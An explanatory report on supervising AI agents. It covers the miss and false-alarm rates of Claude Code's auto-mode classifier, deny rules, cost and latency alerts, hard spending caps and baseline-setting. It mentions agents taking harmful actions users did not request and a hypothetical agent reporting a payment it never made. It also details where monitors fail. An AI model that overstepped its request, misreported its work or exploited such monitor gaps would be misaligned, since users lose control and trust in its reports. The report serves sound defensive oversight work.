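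The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer whose database was at risk. The 13.6% may therefore understate how careful developers are at work. Even so, Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that approval fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant prompts. Willison also notes that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands, and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety results.

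Manual approval causes fatigue partly because it works like a monitor that fires on nearly every action. If one action in 1,000 is overeager, only 0.1% of the prompts are for overeager actions, compared with about 17% of auto mode's blocks.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems, so manual sessions may have involved riskier work.

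People can also supervise an agent without approving each step. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes an earlier study in which Anthropic found that experienced users approved fewer individual actions but interrupted the agent more often. Interrupting takes more effort than clicking on a prompt, so it may be a better sign that someone is paying attention.

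### An independent test on ambiguous tasks

Ji and colleagues gave Claude Code 128 server maintenance tasks, such as cancelling old jobs or deleting unneeded branches. They deliberately made many of the requests ambiguous. Some requests named a single target, while others referred vaguely to a range of items, only some of which the user was allowed to change. They had an exact list of permitted targets for each task, so they could check every action against it.

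Claude attempted 253 actions that changed something, of which 142 were unsafe and 111 safe:

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions | 27 | 115 |
| Safe actions | 22 | 89 |

Auto mode missed 81% of the unsafe actions and raised false alarms on 19.8% of the safe ones. This is partly because 93 of the 253 actions were of routine types that never go to the classifier. Among the 160 actions the classifier did check, it missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and raised false alarms on 31.9% of the safe ones.

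In this test, auto mode blocked 19% of unsafe actions and 20% of safe ones, so a block was almost no guide to whether an action was safe. Results varied by task. When Claude cancelled jobs, auto mode blocked 15 of 32 unsafe actions but only 6 of 57 safe ones.

The classifier also blocked more actions in high-risk environments, where mistakes would do more damage, but it was no better at separating safe actions from unsafe ones. Misses fell from 88.1% in low-risk environments to 74.7% in high-risk ones, while false alarms rose from 9.2% to 34.8%.

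A guardrail that stops few unsafe actions cannot improve the final results much. Claude completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely in auto mode and 38 with no permission checks. Ji and colleagues ran each task once in each mode, so the four-task difference could easily be due to chance.

Claude Opus, another of Anthropic's models, labelled the actions using the lists of permitted targets. A person agreed with 44 of 50 labels. Changing the six disputed labels would lower the miss rate only to 79.6%, so labelling errors are unlikely to explain the result.

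### Why the error rates differ so much

Ji and colleagues stress that their result does not contradict Anthropic's. They designed their tasks so that permitted and forbidden targets looked alike, whereas Anthropic's 52 actions came from ordinary work. Results also differed on other sets of cases. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding runs, and Anthropic then strengthened the classifier against them.

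| Unsafe actions tested | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Apollo's synthetic attacks, after the changes | 7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Overeager actions from Anthropic's staff | 17% |
| Ambiguous maintenance tasks | 81% |

Anthropic changed the classifier between some of these tests, so the type of case is not the only difference between the rows. But even a guardrail that never changed would have different miss rates on different sets of cases. Its overall miss rate is an average:

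overall miss rate = (share of clear cases × misses on clear cases) + (share of ambiguous cases × misses on ambiguous cases)

Suppose a hypothetical guardrail misses 5% of clear unsafe actions and 80% of ambiguous ones. It misses 17% of unsafe actions overall if 16% of them are ambiguous, and 80% if all of them are.

False-alarm rates also depend on the mix. A company whose developers mostly edit and test code in one project may see even fewer false alarms than Anthropic, while one whose agents work on shared servers may see many more.

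Precision can rise even when error rates rise too. In Ji and colleagues' test, 27 of 49 blocks (55%) were correct, about three times the 17% estimated for ordinary work, although the classifier made far more errors. Precision was higher because about 56% of all actions in the test were unsafe, so even random blocking would have been correct about that often.

A team therefore cannot adopt Anthropic's 0.4% and 17% as its own baseline. It can measure its own trigger rate within days and estimate precision by labelling some of the blocked actions. To measure misses, it can build test cases from its own systems, group them into clear and ambiguous requests, and report a miss rate for each group. If the workflow later changes, the team can recalculate the average miss rate from the group rates without repeating the tests.

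### Fixed rules for rare, severe actions

Some actions are too rare for a company to measure the guardrail's miss rate this way. Suppose agents try to delete a production database once in every million checked calls. A company whose agents make 10,000 such calls a day would see one attempt about every 100 days. Collecting 52 attempts, the number Anthropic had, would take about 14 years, and the estimated miss rate would still be rough. The company would also lose a database each time the guardrail missed an attempt.

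OpenAI adds synthetic dangerous cases to its safety tests because its internal traffic contains too few real ones. These cases can show whether a guardrail stops the actions its designers thought of, but not how often an agent will attempt those actions in real work or what else it might do.

The costs also differ greatly. A guardrail should block an action when:

chance that the action is harmful × cost of the harm > cost of a false block

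With invented figures of €1 million for a lost database and €1 of someone's time for a false block, blocking is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm exceeds one in a million. A classifier tested on a few dozen real cases can't estimate a chance that small, so the team should write a fixed rule for such actions that applies every time.

In Claude Code, a deny rule blocks matching commands before they reach the classifier, so the classifier cannot override it. An ask rule always sends a matching command to a person. Users can also write a "hard deny" rule, which the classifier applies even when the user has approved the action. By default, hard deny covers sending code or secrets to outside destinations. Because the classifier has to recognise the action, a hard deny rule can miss an action that a simple match would catch.

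Companies already combine these approaches. Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, use deny rules for the most dangerous commands, including those that delete a folder and its contents. Kunsman turns off auto mode when working on Gusto's production infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand.

Manual review is weaker than a deny rule, because even the testers who had seen few prompts approved most of the dangerous commands. A developer who switches to manual review for one delicate job is probably more alert than a paid tester, but no one has published a measurement of the difference.

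Before turning on a fixed rule, a team can estimate how much legitimate work it would block by counting the ordinary runs in its traces that the rule would have stopped. The team can do this even though it has no record of disasters. For example, a rule might stop agents from deleting databases. If agents legitimately delete one a month, a person can do that by hand. If they delete temporary databases 50 times a day, the rule should cover only production databases.

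A rule that matches the text of a command covers only the forms its author foresaw. Anthropic warns that its built-in check for commands that delete critical folders can miss some of them and does not replace limits set by the operating system. If the agent's account has no permission to delete the production database, the agent cannot delete it, however the command is worded. Willison reaches a similar conclusion about agents in general and looks for ways to run them without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

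A fixed rule may go years without firing, so the team has to test it, as Wu did with new checks. The team can have an agent attempt the forbidden action on a copy of the database with no real data, and repeat the test whenever the agent, its permissions or the rule changes.

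## Token cost and latency: separating an outlier from a hard task

The cost and duration of every run are easy to record but harder to interpret. A coding agent may use ten times its usual number of tokens because it is repeating a failed step or because it is fixing a difficult bug.

### How much the same task can cost

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, April 2026) measured the token use of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with tests that check the solutions. Each of eight models (Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder) attempted every task four times. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Token use differed by up to a factor of 30 between runs of the same task.

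Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run of a task to the second cheapest, then stopped improving. In the expensive runs, agents viewed and edited the same files far more often.

Neither expert ratings nor the models' own forecasts predicted token use well. Experts had estimated how long a developer would need for each task, but the rank correlation between their estimates and token use was only 0.32, where 1 would mean both ranked the tasks in the same order. About 7% of the tasks rated under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated over an hour. When the models inspected a task and forecast their own token use, the correlation with actual use was at most 0.39, and the forecasts were usually too low. Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 spent more than twice as much on the forecast as on the task.

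Costs varied by a similar amount with a newer model. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, ran Kimi K3 2,700 times on five of these tasks. With the same instructions and settings, about two thirds of runs typically fell within a factor of 1.34 of the median cost. On average, the most expensive of four such runs would cost about 1.9 times as much as the cheapest, close to what Bai and colleagues found. Variation of this size would almost never produce a 30-fold gap, so something different probably happened in those runs.

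Costs vary much more in daily work, where the tasks differ. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob et al., 2026) collected 4,265 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex. Requests, the closest equivalent of runs, had a median cost of $0.33 and a mean of $1.01, and 1% cost more than $9.33.

Part of this skew arises because the model rereads the whole conversation at each step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, an agent reads 55,000 tokens in 10 steps but 210,000 in 20, so a run twice as long costs almost four times as much. Caching makes the repeated text cheaper, but that text still accounted for about 60% of the cost in Zhu and colleagues' data.

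### Why "mean plus three standard deviations" fails

Many monitors flag any value more than three standard deviations above the mean. If costs followed a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, this rule would flag about 0.13% of ordinary runs. Agent costs are closer to a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the cost follows the bell curve. If s is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm:

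mean = median × e^(s²/2)

standard deviation = mean × √(e^(s²) − 1)

With s = 1, the mean is 1.65 times the median and the standard deviation is 2.16 times the median. The threshold is therefore about 8.1 times the median, and 1.8% of ordinary runs exceed it. A team with 1,000 runs a day would get 18 false alarms a day instead of one or two.

The rule also cannot flag a suspiciously cheap run, because the mean minus three standard deviations is below zero. For example, a run in which a refund agent reports a payment it never made would probably cost less than usual.

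One runaway run in the baseline can also hide the next. Suppose 999 refund runs cost €0.10 each and one costs €100. The threshold rises to about €9.70, so a later run that costs 90 times the normal amount raises no alarm.

### Thresholds that suit skewed costs

For the same lognormal costs with s = 1, the common alternatives compare as follows:

| Threshold | Multiple of the median cost | Ordinary runs flagged per 1,000 |
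|---|---|---|
| Mean plus three standard deviations | 8.1 | 18 |
| 99th percentile | 10.2 | 10 |
| Three standard deviations on the logarithm of cost | 20.1 | 1.3 |
| 99.9th percentile | 22.0 | 1 |

A percentile threshold works for any distribution, but it needs a lot of data. If a team sets the 99th percentile from 1,000 runs, the true share of ordinary runs above it could be from about 0.5% to 1.7%. With 500 runs, the true 99.9th percentile is probably higher than the cost of the most expensive run recorded.

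Setting a limit on the logarithm takes fewer runs, because the team estimates only an average and a standard deviation. It also gives a lower limit for catching unusually cheap runs. Smékal's results support this method because the spread in dollars grew almost in proportion to the average cost, so one multiple can suit both cheap and expensive tasks. But the limit will be wrong if the logarithms do not follow a bell curve, for example because the workflow mixes two kinds of task.

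Separate baselines for each type of task address that problem. Suppose 90% of the shop's refunds are simple, with a median of 10,000 tokens, and 10% are disputed, with a median of 40,000. Token use within each type is lognormal with s = 0.3. The 99th percentile of all runs together is about 59,000 tokens, and practically every ordinary run above it is a disputed refund. A single limit set there would miss a simple refund that loops and uses 50,000 tokens, five times the median for its type. If each type has its own limit, three standard deviations above the mean of the logarithm, the monitor would flag simple refunds above about 25,000 tokens and disputed ones above about 98,000.

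The benefit depends on how much of the variation comes from the task. Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, gave five models 100 programming problems in four languages. For each model, the choice of problem explained between 73% and 97% of the variation in output tokens. On the same problem, agents also used 28% to 69% more tokens in OCaml, a less common language, than in Python. Live tasks rarely repeat exactly, so a team can only group similar ones, and those groups will explain less of the variation.

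Cost per successful run measures the workflow as a whole by dividing the total cost, including the cost of failed runs, by the number of successes. If 1,000 refund runs cost €100 and 900 succeed, each success costs about €0.11. This metric can hide a fall in quality. If the total cost falls to €80 and only 720 runs succeed, each success still costs about €0.11. The metric also requires a reliable way to recognise success, which cost data alone cannot provide.

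Ratios of this kind can be unstable for small groups. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) compared token use with commits (saved code changes) for 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains. Of the 34 engineers with the highest token use per commit in odd-numbered weeks, only 17 were still in the top tenth in even-numbered weeks. An engineer's tokens per commit also tended to rise in weeks with fewer commits, so a high ratio could reflect a week spent on research or planning.

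### What an expensive run shows

Some evidence suggests that high token use indicates failure. Bai and colleagues found that agents were less accurate on the tasks that used more tokens. Models also generally used more tokens on the 100 tasks that none of them solved than on the 230 that all of them solved. For Kimi K2, the difference was about two million tokens per task. Bai and colleagues suggest that models cannot reliably detect when they are unable to solve a task, so they keep exploring and retrying.

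But tasks that every model fails are probably harder, and hard tasks cost more even when the agent works well. Comparing runs of the same task controls for difficulty, and in that comparison the most expensive runs were not clearly worse than the others. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026), a survey of research on agent costs, also notes that difficult tasks can require extensive exploration, strict checking and recovery from real faults.

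High cost is therefore a better reason to review a run than to stop it. Reviewing expensive runs will turn up more failures than reviewing a random sample, because agents fail more often on hard tasks. But a monitor that stops those runs will also end some that were about to succeed.

Costs can also rise when someone changes the instructions or settings. When Smékal replaced a detailed task description with a short one, the cost rose by 30% on average, and by 115% on one task, with no measurable change in the success rate. Raising the model's reasoning effort from low to maximum increased the average cost almost fivefold.

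A new model can have the same effect. JetBrains engineers used 45% more tokens in weeks when they used only a newly released model than in weeks when they didn't use it at all, at the same number of commits. The engineers chose when to use the model, so they may have given it different work.

IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills* reports that businesses' spending on AI has slowed while their token use has kept growing, mainly because competition has pushed prices down. A team that monitors only spending could miss an agent that has started to use twice as many tokens at half the price. Cost can also rise without any increase in token use, as it did when the Claude Code caching bug made the same tokens more expensive to process.

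A team can distinguish many of these causes by recording each run's token count, cost, model version and effort setting. If most runs become more expensive on the same day, a release or a price change is a more likely cause than hundreds of separate loops.

### Adding a measure of progress

To tell a loop from a hard task, a monitor needs a second signal that shows whether the agent is getting anywhere. For a coding agent, it can use the files the agent views and the tests its code passes:

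| Cost | Progress | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High in one run | The agent keeps viewing unchanged files, and the same tests fail | A loop |
| High in one run | The agent opens new files, and more tests pass | A hard task |
| High in one run | All tests pass, but the agent keeps rewriting the code | Unnecessary work |
| High in most runs since a certain day | Normal | A change of model, instructions, settings or price |

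Wu and colleagues tracked progress by running the tests on every version of a solution that an agent saved. They labelled a new version "stuck" if some tests still failed and no test result had changed. They also found that agents did much unnecessary work. Gemma 4, a small Google model, typically used about 1,800 tokens to reach its first correct Python solution and another 3,600 afterwards.

The repeated file views that Bai and colleagues counted are easier to collect because they need no tests. But an agent has more chances to repeat an action in a long run, so the share of views that are repeats is a better measure than the number of repeats. Agents repeat themselves in successful runs too. On the 230 tasks that every model solved, about half of the file actions by the more expensive models were repeats. A team therefore needs a baseline for this signal too. It should not count a second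 view of a file as a repeat if the file has changed since the first.

As an invented example, suppose 10 of a company's 1,000 daily coding runs are loops. A cost monitor flags 8 of them and 20 hard tasks, so its precision is 29%. The company then keeps a flag only if most of the run's file views are repeat views of unchanged files. If 7 of the 8 loops and 4 of the 20 hard tasks meet this test, precision rises to 64%, but the monitor misses one more loop. Bai and colleagues compared average behaviour across runs and did not test an alarm, so the real gain is unknown.

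The same approach works for tasks that don't involve files. In the refund workflow, an agent that looks up the same order ten times and gets the same answer is probably stuck, but one that checks ten different orders may be handling a large return.

### Burn-rate alerts for latency

Latency is as skewed as cost. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the median request took 38 seconds and the mean was 4.3 minutes, while 1% took longer than 44 minutes. Tool calls caused much of this skew. About 4% of them lasted more than a minute, but those accounted for 85% of all tool time. A slow run may simply be waiting for a long test to finish.

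One solution is to count slow runs and ignore how slow each one was. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter of the company's Site Reliability Workbook, describes how to turn such a count into an alert. An SLO, or service level objective, is a target such as "99% of runs finish within five minutes, measured over 30 days". The target allows 1% of the month's runs to be slow. The burn rate measures how quickly the service is using up that allowance:

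burn rate = share of runs that are slow / share allowed to be slow

At a burn rate of 1, the allowance lasts 30 days. At a burn rate of 14.4, when 14.4% of runs are slow, it lasts about two days. Thirty days is 720 hours, so one hour at that rate uses 14.4/720, or 2%, of the allowance.

Google recommends alerting an engineer when the burn rate exceeds 14.4 over both the last hour and the last five minutes. The one-hour condition prevents an alert over a few slow runs on a busy service. The five-minute condition ends the alert soon after the problem is fixed, while the hourly average is still high. For problems that use up the error budget more slowly, Google adds an alert when the burn rate exceeds 6 over both the last six hours and the last 30 minutes.

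The method fails when there are few runs. At ten runs an hour, one slow run is 10%, below the threshold, but two are 20%. If 1% of runs are normally slow, the chance of at least two in a given hour is:

1 − 0.99^10 − 10 × 0.01 × 0.99^9 ≈ 0.43%

That is about three false alarms in a 720-hour month. A monitor that checks continuously would raise about six, because it also catches pairs split across an hour boundary. The five-minute condition gives almost no protection, because five minutes contain fewer than one run on average, so a single slow run usually meets it.

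Google's suggestions for services with little traffic include sending artificial requests, using a longer time window and combining related services. A team could combine workflows that use the same model provider, or run a known test task every few minutes, although each run uses tokens. If the team kept only the six-hour condition, a workflow with ten runs an hour would set off an alarm by chance about once every three months. But if every run suddenly became slow, the alarm would go off after four slow runs instead of two.

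The target also has to be strict enough that the alert's burn rate is reachable. If a team allows 10% of runs to be slow, a burn rate of 14.4 would require 144% of runs to be slow, so the alert could never fire.

An agent monitor should count a run as slow once it passes the time limit, because a looping run may never finish. A limit set at the slowest 1% of ordinary runs can also miss a change in typical speed. With a limit of 44 minutes, the developers' median request could grow from 38 seconds to ten minutes without triggering the alert. Tracking the median as well would reveal that change.

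### Hard caps on cost and time

An alert notifies someone about a run, whereas a hard cap stops the run when it reaches a fixed amount of money, number of calls or length of time. A team needs to know what is normal before it can set an alert threshold, but to set a cap it only has to decide how much it is willing to lose. If it costs €5 for a person to handle a refund, for example, the shop can stop any refund run once it has cost €5, even on the agent's first day.

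*AI makes mistakes, too* (Albergotti, 2026) describes an agent running without a spending limit. Albergotti, the technology editor of the news site Semafor, left OpenAI's Codex running on a home computer during a trip to Europe. The agent got into a loop and kept reviewing the same data. The account automatically bought $5 of credit whenever it ran out, sometimes more than 20 times a day, and the final bill was almost $500.

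A larger but less well documented case appears in Churchill (2026), *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. According to Churchill, a financial company's accounting agent encountered a corrupted value and repeatedly tried to correct it, making more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour and costing about $50,000. The account is third-hand, based on a news story about a report by Google Cloud and the security company Mandiant, and Churchill does not name the financial company. At those figures, each call cost about $3.30, so a $100 cap would have stopped the agent after some 30 calls, or about seven seconds, whereas an hourly cost alert would have come too late.

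A cap on each run does not limit a project's total cost. Jacobs's *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project* summarises a Financial Times report about an Amazon project that used Claude to match authors with product listings. The project exceeded its budget, which must have been about $190,000, by 860%, and nobody noticed for five months. If the money went on many runs of ordinary cost, only a cap on the whole project would have stopped the overspending.

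Cloud companies have begun to sell such controls. Goldstuck reports in *AWS re:Invent* that Amazon Web Services introduced a service in December 2026 that gives each user, group or application a dollar budget and checks it before a request reaches the model. Customers choose whether reaching the limit triggers an alert or stops further spending.

Cognizant's *The fastest way to scale AI agents* (2026) surveyed managers responsible for technology spending. It found that 97% of organisations had seen at least one agent session exceed its expected cost or activity, but only 32% had a control that stops an agent when it repeats itself. The 97% figure includes small overruns and doesn't measure how often overruns occur. Cognizant sells consulting services to companies that use AI.

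Caps can be tested inexpensively in simulation. SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption* describes an experiment by the security company Forcepoint, in which a research agent read a source that kept suggesting new topics to investigate. Without limits, the agent made 500 calls, the maximum the simulation allowed, at a simulated cost of $10. With a call budget, a depth limit and an automatic stop, it made one call at a simulated cost of $0.02. The article reports no comparison with benign sources, so it does not show how often the same limits would interrupt useful research.

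The main drawback of a cap is that it also stops hard tasks. Wu and colleagues limited each run to 40 turns and ten minutes, which suited short programming problems. In Zhu and colleagues' data from real work, a ten-minute cap would have interrupted between 1% and 10% of requests.

A team can check a proposed cap against its recorded runs. If costs are lognormal with s = 1, a cap at 20 times the median would stop about one ordinary run in 740, and a cap at 50 times the median about one in 22,000. The higher cap still limits a runaway run, so a team can use a low threshold to alert staff and a much higher one to stop the agent.

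A cap can also change during the run. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict how many tokens an agent will need and to update the prediction after each step. Before the run started, its predictions were on average slightly less accurate than those of the best existing method for each case. After updating on the agent's progress, its errors were 28% smaller than the best alternative's. In replays of recorded runs, budgets based on these predictions used 21% fewer tokens than a fixed budget while letting the same share of runs finish. The paper does not show that the saving holds on live traffic.

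Stopping a run can also leave work half done. If the cap ends a refund run after the agent sends the money but before it records the payment, the next run may pay the customer again. The shop should apply the cap either before the payment starts or after it is recorded, and pass the unfinished case to a person.

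## Recording a baseline before setting supervision: the AWS and Google Cloud guidance

Most triggers, unlike a hard cap, depend on what is normal for the workflow, so a team has to record a baseline first. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud, cloud providers that sell tools for running agents, publish guidance. AWS covers how to record the baseline, and Google Cloud covers how to score live runs and turn the scores into alerts.

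### What AWS recommends

AWS's *Appendix A* lists the 150 practices in the company's guide to building and running agents. AWS rates 90 of them, including monitoring behaviour, as high risk if left out, so the ratings do little to help a team decide where to start.

AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* advises teams to collect two to four weeks of data on each agent. The data should include the number of reasoning steps, how often the agent chooses each tool, how often it hands a case to a person, how many tasks it completes and how good its output is. AWS considers latency and error rates necessary but not sufficient, because it expects gradual drift to appear first in behaviour and output quality.

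The right measurements depend on the agent. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* suggests counting outgoing emails and lookups across different customers' records for a customer service agent, and commits and commands for a coding agent. AWS warns that one generic threshold for both would cause false alarms or miss anomalies.

AWS recommends using CloudWatch to turn these data into anomaly bands, which are ranges of expected values that follow hourly, daily and weekly patterns. According to AWS's *Using CloudWatch anomaly detection*, the algorithm trains on at most two weeks of past values, so its training data include each weekday at most twice, even if the team has collected four weeks. AWS's *Create Anomaly Detection Alarm* adds that a new band can take up to three hours to appear and up to two weeks to train. If a team turns on alarms as soon as a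 band appears, those alarms are therefore based on almost no baseline data.

The team sets the width of the band by choosing a number of standard deviations, as AWS describes. For costs, AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* recommends a warning at two standard deviations and a critical alert at three. If values followed a bell curve, 4.6% of ordinary values would fall outside the two-standard-deviation band, so ten metrics checked every hour would produce about 11 false warnings a day.

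AWS also suggests some starting thresholds, such as five times the average number of tokens per session. The number of ordinary runs that exceed this threshold depends on how skewed token use is. Under the lognormal distribution from the discussion of costs, an agent with 600 runs a day would exceed it about ten times a day if s = 1, but only about once every six days if s = 0.5. A team therefore needs to check the multiple against its own runs before using it.

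AWS recommends three separate queues for anomalies. Unusual performance starts an automated investigation, unusual behaviour goes to a person for review, and possible security problems go straight to responders. Separate queues keep signs of an attack from being missed among many reports of slow runs.

### How Google Cloud turns scores into alerts

Google Cloud's online monitors repeatedly sample recent traces, have a judge score them against the customer's chosen metrics, and send the scores to Google Cloud's general monitoring system. Customers can filter the traces by properties such as duration or token use. Filtering for long runs helps a team examine them, but scores from those runs cannot serve as a baseline for the whole workflow.

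An active monitor can also produce no scores if the traces lack required fields, the filter matches nothing or the evaluation fails. A team should therefore record how many runs the judge scored each day, so that it does not mistake missing scores for a week without problems.

Google Cloud's *Configure quality alerts* offers a ready-made alert for each metric and gives two examples of custom ones. One sends an alert when the average task success score falls below 0.8 over 30 minutes, and the other uses 0.7 over an hour. Google Cloud does not say which agents these thresholds suit.

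Google Cloud also handles security separately. Its *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a service that analyses logs and traces outside the agent's run to avoid slowing the agent down. Stopping a harmful action before it happens still requires a guardrail.

### Steps 1 and 2: define the workflow and log every run

The two companies' advice can be combined into an eight-step procedure. The example is the invented shop's refund agent, and all its figures are invented. The agent now handles 600 runs a day, and the team records 14 days, or 8,400 runs, before turning on any alerts.

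The team first writes down what counts as a run. A refund run begins when a customer asks for money back and ends when the payment system confirms the refund, the agent declines it or a person takes over. Questions about late deliveries belong to another workflow. If the shop later counted them as refund runs, the average run would become shorter and cheaper even though the agent handled refunds the same way.

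The team then logs every run, although the judge will score only some of them. Each trace includes the versions of the model, instructions, tools, guardrails and judge. The team postpones optional changes until the recording is over, because a major change on day eight would leave it with two one-week baselines.

### Steps 3 and 4: choose a few signals and label a sample

AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP04 Define and track KPIs for agent workflows* divides useful measurements into four groups: reliability, quality, efficiency and business results. AWS warns that a dashboard without one of these groups can mislead. But every additional alarm also adds false alarms, so the shop logs measurements from all four groups and sets alarms on only three signals:

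- the share of runs that pass the judge
- the share of runs on which a guardrail fires
- the number of runs that cost more than the 99th percentile in the baseline

It also records how many customers dispute a refund decision within 30 days. That figure arrives too late for a daily alarm, but the team can use it to check whether lower scores from the judge go with more disputes.

Staff label a random 100 of the 840 runs that the judge scored during the two weeks. These labels let the team measure the judge's errors with the methods described earlier. However, only about eight of the 100 runs are bad, which is too few to show whether expensive runs are more likely to be bad.

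To find out whether expensive runs are more likely to be bad, staff also read all 84 runs above the 99th percentile of cost. If 25 of them are bad (30%), an expensive run is almost four times as likely to be bad as an average one. If only seven are bad (8%), about the average rate, the signal is useful for controlling costs but does not help identify bad runs. Staff keep these labels separate from those for randomly sampled runs, because mixing them would distort the estimate of average quality.

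### Steps 5 and 6: record the variation and set the triggers

The judge scores 60 runs a day and passes 92% of them. The standard error of a day's pass rate is √(0.92 × 0.08 / 60), or 3.5 percentage points. A limit three standard errors below the normal 92% is therefore about 81.5%, and a day falls below it when 48 or fewer of the 60 runs pass. A week's sample of 420 runs has a standard error of 1.3 points, so its limit is about 88%.

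The other two signals are daily counts. Guardrails fire on 1.5% of runs, or nine a day, with a standard error of three, so the trigger is 18 a day. By definition, 1% of baseline runs, or six a day, cost more than the 99th percentile. The standard error is 2.4, so the trigger is 14 a day.

Three standard errors is only a convention. The shop also has to decide how many false alarms it can tolerate. Investigating one takes half a day, and the team accepts six a year. If runs are independent, the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count, predicts the following:

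| Signal | Normal level | Trigger | False alarms by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, one day | 55 of 60 pass | 48 or fewer pass | About one a year |
| Judge, one week | 386 of 420 pass | 369 or fewer pass | About one in ten years |
| Guardrail firings, one day | 9 | 18 or more | About two a year |
| Runs above the 99th percentile of cost, one day | 6 | 14 or more | About one a year |

The total is about four false alarms a year, which is within the limit. A bell curve would have predicted only one every two years from each daily trigger, because it underestimates how often small counts rise far above their average.

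Raising the shop's guardrail trigger from 18 to 20 would cut false alarms from two a year to about one every three years, but it would also miss more real changes. If the real rate doubled to 18 a day, the chance of an alarm on any one day would be about 35% with the higher trigger, compared with 53% with the current one.

The weekly limit for the judge catches smaller drops that the daily limit often misses. If the true pass rate fell to 80%, the daily limit would have about a 55% chance of firing on the first day and a 91% chance within three days. If it fell only to 86%, the daily limit would fire on about 13% of days, but the weekly limit would have an 88% chance of catching the fall from a full week's sample. The weekly limit fits the advice in AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP02 Evaluate and track ongoing agent performance* to alert on persistent declines rather than single dips.

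The number of false alarms also depends on how often the team checks. With 25 runs an hour, guardrails fire about 0.4 times an hour, so an alert set three standard errors above that rate would trigger at three firings in an hour. An hourly check at this threshold would raise about 58 false alarms a year, compared with two for the daily check.

The same problem would arise if the shop copied Google Cloud's example of 0.8 over 30 minutes. The judge scores only one or two of the shop's runs in half an hour, so a single failed run would usually bring the average below 0.8, and the shop would get four or five false alarms a day. The judge would have to score about 46 runs in each period for a limit of 80% to be three standard errors below a normal pass rate of 92%.

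Unusually low counts can also be informative. A day with one guardrail firing or none would occur by chance about once every two years, so it probably means the guardrail has stopped working.

### Why real variation may require wider limits

The table assumes that every day has the same underlying rate, but the rate can change with the mix of requests. Suppose the 14 daily counts of guardrail firings average nine, as expected, but have a standard deviation of 4.5 instead of three. Chance alone would produce a spread that large less than 1% of the time, so the underlying rate probably varies from day to day.

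With the trigger still at 18, the shop would get about 17 false alarms a year from this signal instead of two. That estimate uses the negative binomial distribution, a common model for counts whose underlying rate changes. If the team instead sets the limit at three observed standard deviations, the trigger becomes 23 and false alarms fall to about three a year.

Scoring more runs does not solve this problem. Suppose the agent's true pass rate varies from day to day with a standard deviation of three points. If the judge scored all 600 runs, the standard error would shrink to 1.1 points and the formula would put the daily limit at 88.7%. Ordinary days would fall below that about once a week. The limit should include both kinds of variation:

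total standard deviation = √(chance variation² + real daily variation²)

With 60 scored runs, the total is √(3.5² + 3²), or 4.6 points, and the limit moves from 81.5% to about 78%. With 600 runs, the total is 3.2 points and the limit is about 82%.

The observed spread is itself uncertain, because it comes from only a few days. If daily counts follow a bell curve and the measured standard deviation is 4.5, the true one could lie anywhere in these ranges, with 95% confidence:

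| Days recorded | Possible true standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 7 | 2.9 to 9.9 |
| 14 | 3.3 to 7.2 |
| 28 | 3.6 to 6.1 |

This gives some support to AWS's guidance to record a baseline for two to four weeks. A single week gives very little information about daily variation, and going from two weeks to four helps less than going from one to two.

The recorded average pass rate of 92% is also uncertain, with a standard error of 0.9 percentage points over 840 runs. Allowing for this error leaves the daily trigger at 48 passes but lowers the weekly limit from 88% to about 87%.

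### Step 7: run the triggers silently

The team now turns on the triggers for another two weeks, but without notifications, so they don't interrupt anyone. If a customer deselects the notification channels, Google Cloud still runs the checks and lists any incidents on a page that staff can read later.

Naveed and colleagues recommend testing thresholds on a later period than the one used to set them. Otherwise, the team is testing the thresholds on the same days they were designed to fit.

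The team will most likely see no alarms, since the expected number in the table is only about 0.15 in two weeks. That would not prove that the limits are right, because by the formula in Şenol's study, 14 days without a false alarm are still compatible with a false-alarm rate of 19% a day. Two or more alarms would be more informative, because they would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. The team would then look for a real change in the agent's work or a source of variation it had overlooked.

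The silent weeks also add 14 daily values to the baseline. The team compares the average and spread of these values with those from the first two weeks, which can reveal a poorly set limit even if no trigger fired.

A silent trial on normal traffic cannot show whether a trigger will catch a fault. Naveed and colleagues suggest testing this with past incidents or deliberately injected faults. The shop could give a test copy of the agent last year's returns policy, run 60 old requests through it and see whether the daily trigger fires. This would test every step from the trace to the judge to the alert, but only for a fault someone has thought of.

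A real fault during the trial would not alert anyone either, so someone should read the incident list each day, and triggers that need no baseline should stay on.

### Step 8: decide what each trigger does

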